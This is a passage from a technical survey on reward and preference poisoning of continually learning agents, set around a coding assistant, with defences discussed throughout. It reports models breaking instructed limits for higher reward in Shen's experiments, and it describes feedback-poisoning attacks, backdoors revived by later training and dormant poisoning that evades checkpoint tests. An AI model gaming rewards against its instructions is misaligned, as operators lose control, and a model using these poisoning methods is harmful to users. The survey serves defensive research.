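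An attacker who doesn't know the environment has to estimate it first. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give an attack that does this, in which the total tampering grows as T^(3/4) over T episodes, or about 32,000 at a million episodes before constants. The guarantee covers one family of learners and requires several conditions on the data. If the attack's own checks fail, another attack may still work. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an attack that needs less preparation and no knowledge of the reward function. In its experiments, a small amount of tampering gradually moved learners close to the target actions.

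### Experiments with learned features

Most environments do not come with features that make them linear. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues therefore used CTRL, a method that trains neural networks to find such features, on four standard environments. Because training is partly random, different runs on the same environment produced different features. The test labelled some of the results attackable and others resistant. For each environment, they collected 100 of each and attacked a learner for up to 20,000 episodes. They obtained the target policies by training agents on altered rewards. In Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the target was to run backwards. In MountainCar it was to climb the wrong hill, and in Pendulum to hold the pendulum at 90 degrees instead of upright. In FrozenLake, a small grid world, the attack counted as successful if the agent failed to reach its goal.

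They checked each label in two ways. First, they fitted a straight line to the attacker's accumulated cost over the first 500 time steps and checked whether later costs stayed below it. Second, they checked whether the learner ended up showing the attacker's chosen behaviour. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the result matched the label.

| Environment | Attackable: cost levelled off | Attackable: target behaviour appeared | Resistant: cost did not level off | Resistant: target behaviour did not appear |
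|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100 | 100 | 94 | 91 |
| MountainCar | 100 | 98 | 92 | 88 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 97 | 95 | 93 |
| FrozenLake | 100 | 98 | 100 | 93 |

The labels predict the results well, but they are wrong more often when they mark a case as resistant, which is the more serious error for security. In 7% to 12% of the cases labelled resistant, the learner still showed the attacker's behaviour. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also stopped CTRL's training early and tuned its settings by hand to get enough cases of each kind. If poorly trained features were more often labelled resistant, some attacks may instead have failed because the learner had trouble learning any demanding policy from those features.

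Another experiment added noise to artificial linear MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions. When the noise was in the reward weights, the label stayed the same in at least 98% of clear cases. For cases with ε* within 0.1 of zero, agreement fell to 60% at the highest noise level. Noise in the transition probabilities changed no labels, but even a little noise in the features changed many. This sensitivity to feature noise is a serious weakness in practice, since an operator would have to learn the features from data.

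Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that the theorem applies to the learned linear representation and may not hold for the original environment. Yet they conclude that intrinsic robustness is "a strong safeguard" in applied systems. The caution fits the evidence better, because a coding assistant has far more states than these environments, and nobody has shown that a short list of features captures how its users respond.

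### What robust learners give up

An operator can also make the learner tolerate some false rewards, for example by enlarging its exploration bonus. If an attacker can alter rewards by at most C in total, it can shift the average reward of an action tried N times by at most C/N. A learner that adds C/N to each action's bonus won't dismiss an action until it has tried it often enough to rule out a shift of that size. In the two-edit example, with C = 7,700, the learner would keep trying B until the attacker had used up this budget, and B's average would then recover.

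This protection lowers the learner's total reward even if no attacker appears. With honest rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, the learner would try the worse edit about 7,700 / 0.6 ≈ 12,800 extra times and lose 0.6 each time, for a total loss of about 7,700, equal to the attack budget it guards against. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) reports that the loss also grows linearly with the budget for another family of bandit algorithms. In its simulations, with an attack budget of 25, the regret of ordinary learners climbed rapidly throughout, while that of the robust versions rose slowly after the first few steps.

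A better algorithm cannot remove this extra regret in general. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) gives a learner whose extra regret is proportional to C × H × d, where H is the episode length and d measures the complexity of the environment. It also proves a lower bound that matches this regret up to logarithmic factors. An operator who doesn't know C must choose a tolerance in advance, and the guarantee holds only if C does not exceed it.

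Rangi and colleagues cite an earlier robust learner whose regret is of order √T + C², where T is the number of episodes and C is the size of the attack. Over a million episodes, an attack with C = 1,000 makes the C² term as large as the number of episodes. Ignoring constants, the guarantee is therefore informative only when C is well below 1,000.

Removing outliers is simpler but can miss this kind of attack. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) includes for comparison an algorithm that discards a fixed fraction of the highest and lowest rewards for each action, then averages the rest. This helps if the attacker alters a small share of each action's rewards. In the two-edit example, the attacker alters only 1.1% of all rewards, but these include every reward for edit B, so no unaltered ones remain to average.

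Other defences try to limit the damage from false rewards the learner may already have. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem et al., 2023) presents a method for computing policies whose expected return under the true rewards is at least as high as their return under the poisoned ones, so the operator can calculate a guaranteed minimum from the poisoned data. The guarantee assumes that the attacker alters the rewards no more than necessary, and it may fail if the attacker alters them more.

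Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023) consider an attacker that adapts in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*. They model defence as a game of T rounds in which the defender adjusts a parameter of the defence according to how well earlier choices worked. Their method does worse than a defender who knew the best parameter from the start by only about √T in total, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate. This guarantee compares the method only with other settings of the same defence, so if every setting performs badly against a particular attacker, the method can meet the guarantee and still leave the agent with a bad policy.

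## Experiments: how behaviour changes without an attacker

An update can remove a secure behaviour even if nobody has tampered with the rewards or meant to change that behaviour. Experiments measure how much updates change policies in practice, whereas the limits calculated earlier cover only the worst case. Most of these experiments record average scores, so they give only indirect evidence about security.

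### Policy churn

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often a single update changes an agent's preferred action. They studied DoubleDQN and R2D2, two agents that learn to play Atari video games. Each agent uses a neural network to estimate the value of every action, and its preferred action is the one with the highest estimate. Each also keeps an older copy of its network to stabilise learning. When the copy was one update behind, Schaul and colleagues gave both networks the same stored states and counted how often the two networks preferred different actions.

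Across 15 games, each update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2, although a DoubleDQN update used only 32 stored experiences. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states, and the median guess was 1,000. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states.

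Scores can stay level because many of these changes don't affect the reward. In some states every action leads to the same result, and in others two routes reach the same place. A steady score therefore doesn't show that the policy is steady. If users of a coding assistant keep the secure and insecure versions of an edit equally often, both versions earn the same reward, and churn can replace the secure version with the insecure one without showing up in the operator's statistics.

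To find the cause, Schaul and colleagues changed one part of the training at a time. Churn stayed high when they held the agent's training data constant, and also when they replaced its moving learning targets with recorded game results. It fell sharply only when they replaced deep learning with a linear model. They suggest that churn requires both a network in which any update can affect every state and a noisy learning process.

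The 9% figure comes from DoubleDQN and is not an estimate for current language models. DoubleDQN's preferred action is always the one with the highest estimated value, so a tiny change can switch it when two estimates are close. A language model's probabilities change more smoothly. Schaul and colleagues thought that agents with smoother policies might churn less, although one preliminary result suggested the opposite. Operators also release checkpoints after many small updates, so they need to know how much behaviour changes between releases.

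### How an update reaches other states

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, define churn as the change in a network's output for inputs outside the training batch. For a small update on input s, the change in the output f at another input s̄ is roughly

step size × [∇f(s̄) · ∇f(s)] × error at s,

where ∇f lists how strongly each weight affects the output. The product in brackets is large when the two inputs depend on the same weights.

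For example, suppose an assistant scores each request by adding a weight of 2 if it involves other people's passwords and a weight of 1 if it asks for a script, and refuses if the total exceeds 2.5. A request for a password-stealing script scores 3, so the assistant refuses. Users then reward it for helping with ordinary scripts, and each update lowers the script weight a little. Once that weight falls below 0.5, the assistant will also write the password-stealing script, although no update involved passwords.

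Many agents train one network to estimate values and another to choose actions. Tang and Berseth show that unintended changes (churn) in either network bias the other's updates, so errors can accumulate over many updates.

Their remedy, CHAIN, draws a second batch of stored experience at each update and penalises changes in the network's output on that batch. It reduced churn and usually raised scores. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, a PPO agent with networks four times the usual width scored 3,014 on average without CHAIN and 4,917 with it. An operator could fill the second batch with requests that the assistant must refuse, but Tang and Berseth did not test this. Like the limits on update size, the penalty compares the network only with a recent version, so refusals could still weaken gradually.

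### Forgetting old behaviour and failing to learn new behaviour

Catastrophic forgetting happens when new learning overwrites what an agent learned earlier. It can cause a regression, where an updated agent fails at something an earlier version did correctly. For example, an operator might train an assistant to stop writing passwords to log files. If later feedback rarely involves log files, the reward does little to reinforce the fix, and updates for other tasks can undo it.

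Plasticity is an agent's ability to keep learning new things. An agent that has lost it may be unable to learn a fix for a newly discovered weakness, even if the operator supplies the right rewards.

In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested for both effects by having an agent called Rainbow play a repeating sequence of Atari games. It trained on each game for 20 million frames, then switched to the next without resetting its weights. With five games in the sequence, it spent 80 million frames on the other four before returning to a given game. Its store of past experience held only a million frames, so by then it had no examples of that game left.

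Rainbow learned fairly well on its first visit to each game. On later visits to most games it learned more slowly and usually finished with a lower score, and eventually it stopped improving. Forgetting alone can't explain this, because an agent that had forgotten a game completely but could still learn would reach its first-visit score again each time. Abbas and colleagues used that score as their comparison.

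Measurements inside the network suggest a reason. Each time the agent returned to the game Alien, its weights changed less than before, even though its prediction errors remained large. Fewer of the network's units were active, and an inactive unit passes no learning signal to the weights that feed it. Abbas and colleagues reduced the problem by using units that respond to both positive and negative inputs.

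Switching between unrelated games is a harsh test, and a coding assistant's work probably changes more gradually. When Abbas and colleagues changed only the rules within a game, they found clear loss of plasticity in only one of three games, Breakout. In Freeway, the agent recovered faster on later visits and exceeded its earlier scores. Each curve averages only five runs because some experiments took 50 days. They present the results as a demonstration that such failures can happen.

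In more recent work, the effect depended heavily on the learning method. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, trained PPO agents in 24 changing environments. In one, the agent balanced a pole through ten tasks that differed only in the noise added to its observations. An ordinary agent averaged 62 points, while one that restarted from scratch at every task averaged 300. A version of CHAIN for continual learning reached 160, and a penalty for moving far from the initial weights reached 266. Across 16 video games, this version of CHAIN had a total score of 102, against 55 for the ordinary agent and 71 for the one that restarted.

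*Forager* (2026), a small test environment for continual learning, gave a milder result. A DQN-family agent showed no severe loss of plasticity. PPO did, but the same penalty for moving away from the initial weights eliminated the loss. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* proposes changing the network to combine a fixed pathway with a learned one. In *Plasticine*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) collect more than 13 remedies and six measures of plasticity for comparison, but they describe accurate measurement as an open question.

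These remedies could create new security problems. Restarting an agent restores its ability to learn but deletes every fix it has learned, and resetting only the inactive parts of its network might delete some fixes. Penalizing an agent for moving away from its initial weights could preserve refusals if it started from a safety-trained checkpoint, but might also make the agent slower to learn new fixes. The experiments measured scores in games and control tasks, so they don't show how large these risks are.

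An agent that can no longer learn well may still lose its tested behaviour. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that churn grew as plasticity fell, because the learning signals from different inputs became more alike, so each update affected the agent's outputs for more inputs. Such an agent could therefore fail to learn a new security fix and also lose old ones.

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) includes a maze in which lava becomes harmful partway through training. The PPO agent did not reach the maximum score after the change. This shows that further training doesn't guarantee full adaptation to a new hazard, though the cause might not be a loss of plasticity.

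### Safety behaviour in language models

Few experiments have directly measured how reinforcement learning with untampered rewards changes a language model's safety behaviour. Two such experiments reached different results, apparently because unsafe behaviour increased the reward in only one of them.

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights, on tasks with explicit limits. In one task, the agent completed computing jobs and could send some of the work to an external service. Its instructions limited the number of external requests, but the software didn't enforce the limit. The reward accurately measured completed work, so an agent that exceeded the limit completed more work and received a higher reward. Shen confirmed that the agent could always meet the basic goal within the limit.

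One copy of the model trained on this reward alone. A second copy trained on the same reward but lost one point whenever it broke a rule. The table compares both with the original model over 48 attempts each. A profitable violation is one that earned more than any rule-abiding attempt could.

| Result | Original model | Trained on work alone | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task without breaking a rule | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
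| Committed a profitable violation | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Work done under the strict limit (1 = all) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done under a generous limit (1 = all) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on work alone made the model better at its job and much more likely to break the rules. An operator who compared only the amount of verified work would have released the copy that broke the limit in three out of four attempts. The fall from 72.9% to 25.0% is too large to plausibly be chance. The 0% result is less certain, because by the 3/n rule the true rate could be as high as about 6%, or higher if attempts at the same task aren't independent.

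Shen also varied the share of training tasks that rewarded breaking a rule. At an intermediate stage, the rate of profitable violations was 18.8% when only a quarter of the tasks rewarded them and 81.3% when all of them did. But as training on the mixed tasks continued, the rate rose to 97.9% after 128 updates. A test at the intermediate stage would therefore have greatly underestimated the later risk.

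The penalty works in principle if it exceeds the extra reward from breaking a rule. If the best permitted result earns 0.7 and the best forbidden one earns 1.0, any penalty above 0.3 makes the permitted result score higher. In Shen's tasks, the environment recorded every violation. A coding assistant's operator usually can't record them all, because users may accept an insecure edit without noticing the problem. Shen's results also come from one small model on tasks designed to reward violations, and they don't show how often real work does the same.

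Cho, Song and colleagues (*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, 2025) studied models trained by reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems with automatically checked answers. They tested models of 7 and 32 billion weights on 1,418 prompts from five sets of unsafe instructions, using two automatic judges. They report that this training maintained or improved safety while improving reasoning.

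Their theory helps explain the difference from Shen's results. When a model can answer a request in several ways, training with a KL penalty of strength β ideally multiplies the probability of each way by exp(g/β), where g is its success rate, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If safe and unsafe ways succeed equally often, their shares don't change. But suppose 90% of the model's answers are safe at first, and safe answers succeed 60% of the time while unsafe ones succeed 90% of the time. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the ratio of unsafe to safe answers by about 20, and the safe share falls to 31%.

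Cho and colleagues' training put little pressure on the models to become less safe, because refusing to help with a crime has little to do with solving an equation. In Shen's tasks, unsafe behaviour earned more reward. A coding assistant could face either situation, depending on the request. The theory describes an ideal end point and leaves out the accidental effects of shared weights, so churn is still possible when reward and safety are independent.

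More evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier findings that harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training, and that the choice of examples matters. One earlier study it describes selected harmless examples that resembled harmful ones inside the network, and training on them reduced safety. *Safety Offset Learning* itself trains a model to answer harmless requests that it wrongly refuses, and examines when this also makes the model answer harmful requests.

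A continual learner could receive similar training from ordinary users. A needless refusal annoys them and gets a low reward, so updates make such refusals less likely. If the network uses the same weights to refuse harmful requests, it may refuse those less often too. This regression is plausible, but supervised examples and user rewards produce different updates, so the size of the effect may differ.

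The damage may be reversible. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that models lose refusals after harmless fine-tuning because the training disrupts the internal mechanism that directs harmful requests to a refusal, and that this also explains why safety can be recovered. In reinforcement learning, Shen found that further training with the penalty reduced profitable violations in a model that had already learned to break the rules, but did not eliminate them.

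## Experiments: attacks that work through feedback and later training

A person with an ordinary user account can change a language model's behaviour for everyone else by sending it requests and rating its replies. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *LLM Hypnosis* on models with about 7 billion weights. The model writes every reply in this attack, so the attacker can only encourage something the model already produces. In most earlier experiments on poisoned feedback, the attacker wrote both the request and the reply.

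If a coding assistant never proposes an insecure edit, such an attacker has nothing to reward. The attacker therefore words a request so that the model sometimes gives the wanted reply and sometimes an ordinary one, then rates the wanted reply up and the ordinary one down. The operator later trains on those ratings.

### Why the wanted reply must appear only sometimes

Suppose the model gives the wanted reply with probability p and an ordinary reply otherwise. Under the policy gradient rule from the opening section, with a reward of 1 for the wanted reply and 0 for the other, the average push towards the wanted reply is proportional to

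p × (1 − p).

The factor p is how often the model gives the reply the attacker wants to reward. The factor 1 − p is how much further the model can move toward that reply, which is zero once it gives the reply every time. The product falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.01, where the same number of requests has about a twenty-fifth of the effect. Hillel and colleagues state the same two conditions for the learning rule they used. They add that the attacker's request should resemble the requests it is meant to influence, so that the change carries over to other users.

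It was easy to get the wanted reply in close to half of attempts: it appeared in 43% with GPT-5, 47% with Qwen 2.5-7B and 68% with Zephyr-7B. Hillel and colleagues did not train GPT-5 on the ratings, so its figure shows only that a much stronger model also produces the replies the attack needs.

### What the ratings changed

The main experiments trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 rated replies, 200 from the simulated attacker and the rest from UltraFeedback, a public collection of preferences. Training used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes positively rated replies more likely and negatively rated ones less likely, while discouraging large departures from the original model.

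To find an upper limit, Hillel and colleagues first gave the attacker direct access to the training data. They then restricted the attacker to prompts and ratings. The table shows how often the trained model gave the attacker's answer.

| Attacker's goal | Access | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | Writes training examples | 97% | 93% |
| False claims about an invented animal | Prompts and ratings | 51% to 65% | Model kept its original answer |
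| False financial news | Prompts and ratings | 81% | Model kept its original answer |
| Insecure code | Prompts and ratings | 53% | 60% |

Before training, the model chose the false claim about the animal in 5% of cases. The higher rate, 65%, came from requests that included the question other users would later ask.

False facts appeared in open answers only in a preliminary trial in which 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, and then in just 16% of replies. Insecure code required far fewer poisoned examples. With the standard 200, the model skipped the check of a server's identity in 60% of its solutions, which allows a third party to intercept the connection. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favor something it can already do than to make it contradict what it has learned. That would make coding assistants vulnerable, because a model trained on a great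 deal of public code has already learned many insecure ways to write a program.

The attack had little effect on the model's general ability. On TinyMMLU, a short exam across many academic subjects, the score fell from 63.2% to 62.9% in the experiment with direct access and rose by about two points after the attack with false news. An update gate that compares such scores would release the poisoned checkpoint, because the exam doesn't test the behavior that the attack changed. A test for missing identity checks would catch this attack, but the operator would have to guess which insecure behavior the attacker had chosen.

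These experiments used batch preference tuning, in which the operator collects ratings and trains on them once, so they leave out two effects of live reinforcement learning. The attacker could benefit from earlier updates, because once the insecure edit appears in reply to plain requests, the attacker can rate those replies and no longer needs a specially worded request. But honest users would also encounter the edit, and some would reject it.

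The result also depends on the learning rule. With Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of replies instead of single ratings, the attack produced an 11% effect in multiple choice and appeared in 5% of open answers. These effects are several times smaller than those with KTO, though Hillel and colleagues call them comparable. A poisoned share of 10% is high for a service with millions of users.

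### Whether honest users dilute an attacker

Operators can hope that one attacker's ratings will disappear among those of many honest users. There is mathematical support for this. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, cite a 2025 analysis by Nika and others, in which an attacker who adds false comparisons needs a number that grows in proportion to the dataset. Yang and colleagues study an attacker who instead reverses existing comparisons. For DPO with a simple class of policies, they prove that the attacker must reverse at least

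‖g‖ / (2β)

comparisons to reach a target policy exactly. Here g is the gradient of the training loss on the honest data, measured at the attacker's target, so its length ‖g‖ expresses how strongly the honest data pull the policy away from that target. The setting β determines how much one comparison counts. If ‖g‖ is 100 and β is 0.1, the attacker has to reverse at least 500 comparisons. If every honest comparison appeared twice, the pull would roughly double, and so would this minimum.

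Hillel and colleagues found that ordinary feedback gave much less protection. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false financial news in 73% of cases, against 34% without any poison. The attack's success depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. The researchers suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback about other subjects pushes in unrelated directions and cancels little of their effect.

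The two findings are compatible if dilution depends on honest feedback about the same situation. In Yang and colleagues' model, a comparison has no net effect against the attacker if it doesn't involve the features the attacker wants to change. The proofs also concern an attacker who wants to determine the whole policy, whereas Hillel and colleagues' attacker wanted to change one kind of answer. A general collection such as UltraFeedback probably contains few examples that contradict one specific false headline, so little of the honest feedback would have countered the attack.

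For a coding assistant, the relevant number is therefore the attacker's share of feedback on the targeted kind of request. Suppose an operator trains on a million honest ratings, and one request in a thousand involves encryption. An attacker who adds 200 ratings on encryption requests supplies 0.02% of all feedback but 17% of the feedback on encryption. If the attacker instead targets a library that appears in one request in 100,000, honest users supply only ten ratings to the attacker's 200.

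### Defences on the feedback channel

Hillel and colleagues test no defence, so the case for the measures below rests mostly on reasoning about how the attack works.

An operator can filter feedback before training on it, for example by discarding ratings of replies whose wording the user supplied in the request, although this would also remove honest ratings of edited or translated text. Blocking particular phrases would be less effective, because the attack worked with several differently worded requests. For code, the operator could run a security scanner on every reply that users upvoted, but it would find only the weaknesses it is built to detect.

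A more general filter would use another language model to judge whether each rating is reasonable, but it may remove the most useful feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise their answers with and without a user's feedback. The revisions with feedback fixed the user's problem much more often. When a fix depended on the feedback, automatic judges often failed to recognise it and preferred a worse answer. A filter that relied on such a judge over the user would discard some of these corrections.

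Capping each user's influence forces an attacker to control more accounts. If an operator accepts at most five ratings per account in each update, an attacker who needs 100 poisoned examples in one update must control 20 accounts. The cap has to cover a long period, because if it resets with every update and the operator updates every two hours, a single account can submit 100 ratings in less than two days. Even a long-term cap only raises the number of accounts needed, so it helps little where accounts are free and the operator can't tell which ones belong to the same person.

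Delaying the use of feedback gives the operator time to find suspicious accounts and to see whether users later undo the edits they accepted. But a learning rule that needs on-policy data works badly with old feedback. With an update every two hours, feedback held for a week comes from a policy 84 versions old. An operator could instead train immediately, record which feedback went into each checkpoint, and roll back to an earlier one after discovering an attack. This limits how long the damage lasts, but users receive the poisoned policy until the rollback.

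Such a recovery requires good records. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) list manipulation of the feedback interface as a form of live data poisoning, and online updates as a cause of drift. They argue that operators should expect some attacks to succeed and keep audit logs that let them detect attacks and reconstruct what happened.

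### Hidden behaviour that later training brings back

Training on clean data can make a planted behaviour seem to disappear without removing it. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights in stages, first with supervised fine-tuning and then on human preferences. An attacker could corrupt part of the data at each stage.

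Corrupting 90 of the 4,500 examples that taught the model to refuse (2%) was enough to plant the backdoor. The model then complied with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Preference training on clean data reduced this rate to nearly zero, so the backdoor would appear to be gone if the model were tested at that point.

In one series of experiments, the preference stage used PPO with a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons and supplies the reward. Corrupting 5% of those comparisons had little effect on a model whose first training stage was clean, but it restored the backdoor in a model whose first stage the attacker had also corrupted. With DPO, corrupting only the preference stage could be enough, but splitting the corrupted examples between the two stages worked better than putting them all in one.

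A continual learner goes through many more training stages than these models did. If the same interaction occurs between batches of user feedback, an update gate could correctly classify each batch as harmless on its own and still miss their combined effect. Sanderson and colleagues studied only two or three stages, so their results don't show how long a suppressed backdoor would survive ordinary updates.

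### Dormant poisoning

In dormant poisoning, the attacker publishes a model that behaves safely until someone else trains it on harmless data, which triggers harmful behaviour. The attacker needs control of the original model but doesn't need to know what data the next person will use.

*Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) introduced the attack. The attacker simulates a short period of ordinary training and adjusts the published weights so that the model behaves safely before such training and harmfully after it. In one experiment, a poisoned Llama model with 3 billion weights complied with 3.1% of harmful requests at release, compared with 4.4% for an unpoisoned version. After 2,000 training steps on ordinary programming examples, the rates rose to 89.9% for the poisoned model and 42.7% for the unpoisoned one. Because both rates rose sharply, an operator could not conclude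 from a rise alone that a model was poisoned.

The attack's success depends heavily on how the next person trains the model. One version inserted a brand name into replies. After training on medical questions at the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each update, this behaviour appeared in 43.6% of replies. It appeared in only 0.6% at twice the usual rate and 4.8% at a fifth of the usual rate. Gloaguen and colleagues call the attack robust to such choices, but these figures hardly support that. Still, if thousands of people download the model, the attacker needs only some of them to use settings that work. The behaviour also appeared in 12% of replies after DPO, although the attacker had simulated only supervised training.

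Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026) extended the attack from harmful text to harmful actions in *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*. They poisoned two agents that call software tools and two that read screenshots and operate a computer, giving each agent three harmful behaviours. For the tool-using agents, these concerned cybercrime, disinformation and fraud. Lee and colleagues then trained every agent on ordinary tasks that contained no harmful behaviour, for just 100 steps of eight examples each.

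The table gives the percentage of test cases in which the agent took a harmful action. The separate tests used tools or kinds of risk that the attacker had not trained on. The last column shows the result with a defence that Lee and colleagues call Lookahead.

| Agent | Test | At release | After training | After training with Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (tools) | Targeted behaviours | 1.0 | 98.7 | 0.0 |
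| | Separate test | 27.0 | 89.0 | 7.0 |
| Granite-4.2-8B (tools) | Targeted behaviours | 0.3 | 97.3 | 0.0 |
| | Separate test | 26.0 | 83.0 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (screen) | Targeted behaviours | 10.5 | 81.6 | 6.4 |
| | Separate test | 36.0 | 79.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (screen) | Targeted behaviours | 9.6 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| | Separate test | 7.0 | 41.0 | 0.0 |

Ordinary forgetting seems too weak to explain increases this large. In a related experiment with text replies, Lee and colleagues trained a clean Qwen3-4B and a poisoned one on the same school maths problems. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.5% to 9.5% in the clean model and from 0% to 61.5% in the poisoned one.

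### Why tests of the released checkpoint miss it

A behavioural test gives inputs to a checkpoint and examines the outputs. It can miss dormant poisoning, which changes how the weights will respond to an update without necessarily changing the checkpoint's current outputs.

A model with two weights, u and v, shows how this can happen. Suppose it multiplies the danger of each request by u × v and refuses if the result is high enough. In one copy u = 1 and v = 1, and in another u = 0.1 and v = 10. The product is 1 in both, so the copies give the same answer to every possible request, and no set of test requests can distinguish them. If an update then lowers u by 0.1 in both copies, the product falls to 0.9 in the first, which still refuses almost everything it refused before, and to 0 in the second, which no longer refuses anything.

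A tester has a better chance of finding the poison by changing the checkpoint before testing it. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend testing after fine-tuning and report that the harmful behaviour emerges within a few hundred steps. They also suggest two substitutes that need less compute, adding random noise to the weights or storing them at lower precision, either of which can activate the behaviour. But a clean result covers only the changes the tester tried. Activation depends on the learning rate and the data, so a trial that differs from the agent's later training could miss the poison. For an agent that keeps learning, the most informative trial would use the operator's own learning rule and a realistic stream of feedback.

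### A defence that previews each update

Lookahead exploits the attacker's need to make the released model look safe. Before training starts, the operator collects 50 harmful requests and records how the released model responds to each. The model also writes a harmless version of every request. For instance, a request to install software from an untrusted link becomes a request to open the official download page.

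At each training step, Lookahead estimates what the next update would do to these responses. It adds a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = μ × average of [max(0, δ) + max(0, δ′)].

Here δ measures how much less likely the recorded response would become on the harmful request, δ′ measures how much more likely it would become on the harmless version, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. If the probability of a one-word refusal would fall from 0.9 to 0.6, δ is the logarithm of 0.9/0.6, or about 0.41. If the refusal would become more likely, δ is negative and adds nothing to the penalty. The δ′ term discourages the model from also refusing harmless requests.

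Both terms compare the previewed model with the released one, whereas PPO compares each update with the previous version, so the penalty grows as small losses add up over many updates. Lee and colleagues trained a poisoned Qwen3-4B on maths, then medical questions, then programming. With Lookahead, the model complied with 1.0%, 1.0% and 1.5% of harmful requests after the three stages, compared with 61.5%, 64.5% and 73.0% without a defence. With Lisa, a rival method, the rate stayed below 5% for the first two stages but reached 23% in the third.

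Mixing the recorded safe responses into the training data also suppressed the attack, but after the maths training the model refused 44% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 2% with Lookahead. On a 3-billion-weight model, Lookahead took up to 17% longer per training step than the other defences.

The 50 requests limit what Lookahead can protect, and an attacker who knew them could target behaviour they leave out. On the separate test, harmful actions fell below their release level in three of the four agents, but in the Granite agent they stayed at the release level of 26%. The recorded responses may also be unsafe. When Lee and colleagues replaced a quarter of them with harmful ones, harmful actions in the smaller screen-reading agent rose from 6.4% to 20.8%. Replacing half raised the rate to 49.1%. All the experiments used models of up to 8 billion weights and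 supervised training on a fixed dataset. An agent that learns from rewards would produce different updates.

### Earlier attacks on agents during live learning

Older work on deep reinforcement learning attacked agents while they were learning. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) explains why these attacks are harder than poisoning a fixed dataset. With a fixed dataset, an attacker can examine all the data and plan the best changes before training begins. An online agent generates its data as it learns, so the attacker must choose each change without seeing the data that will follow. Each change can also alter the agent's next actions, and therefore the data it learns from later.

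Earlier attacks on online learners avoided part of this difficulty by assuming that the attacker knew exactly how the environment responds to every action. The 2020 work introduced VA2C-P, an attack that does not need this knowledge. It works against deep policy gradient learners, the family that includes Cursor's assistant. The attacker still needs a way to tamper with the training process, which an ordinary user lacks.

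Later research, such as the 2023 black-box attack, has made weaker attackers more effective, while Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues' theorem shows limits on what an attacker can achieve with little reward poisoning. In work on language models, attackers corrupt human preferences instead of numerical rewards. Sanderson and colleagues cite experiments in which corrupted preference data planted backdoors, and others in which DPO was easier to poison than PPO. Hillel and colleagues later studied an attacker who controlled only the prompts and ratings, not the replies.

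Hillel and colleagues give their attacker realistic access, but the model they attack trains on only one batch. Older attacks on live learners assume more access than a user has. A direct test for a deployed assistant would give one simulated attacker an ordinary account among many honest users, update the policy over hundreds of rounds, and measure how the attacker's success changes with each limit on feedback.

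## Experiments: test methods for policies and for learners

Most test methods for reinforcement learning agents search for situations in which one trained policy fails. The operator of an agent that keeps learning also needs tests that stay useful after the policy changes, and a way to find out how the agent will behave after it learns from new experience. Researchers have studied these two problems far less.

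### Test cases and oracles

A test case fixes the agent's starting situation. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) also fixes the simulator's random numbers, so the same policy always produces the same episode. An oracle is the rule for deciding whether an episode counts as a failure. For the coding assistant, a test case could be a set of files and a request to add a login page, and the oracle could be a program that searches the edited files for exposed passwords.

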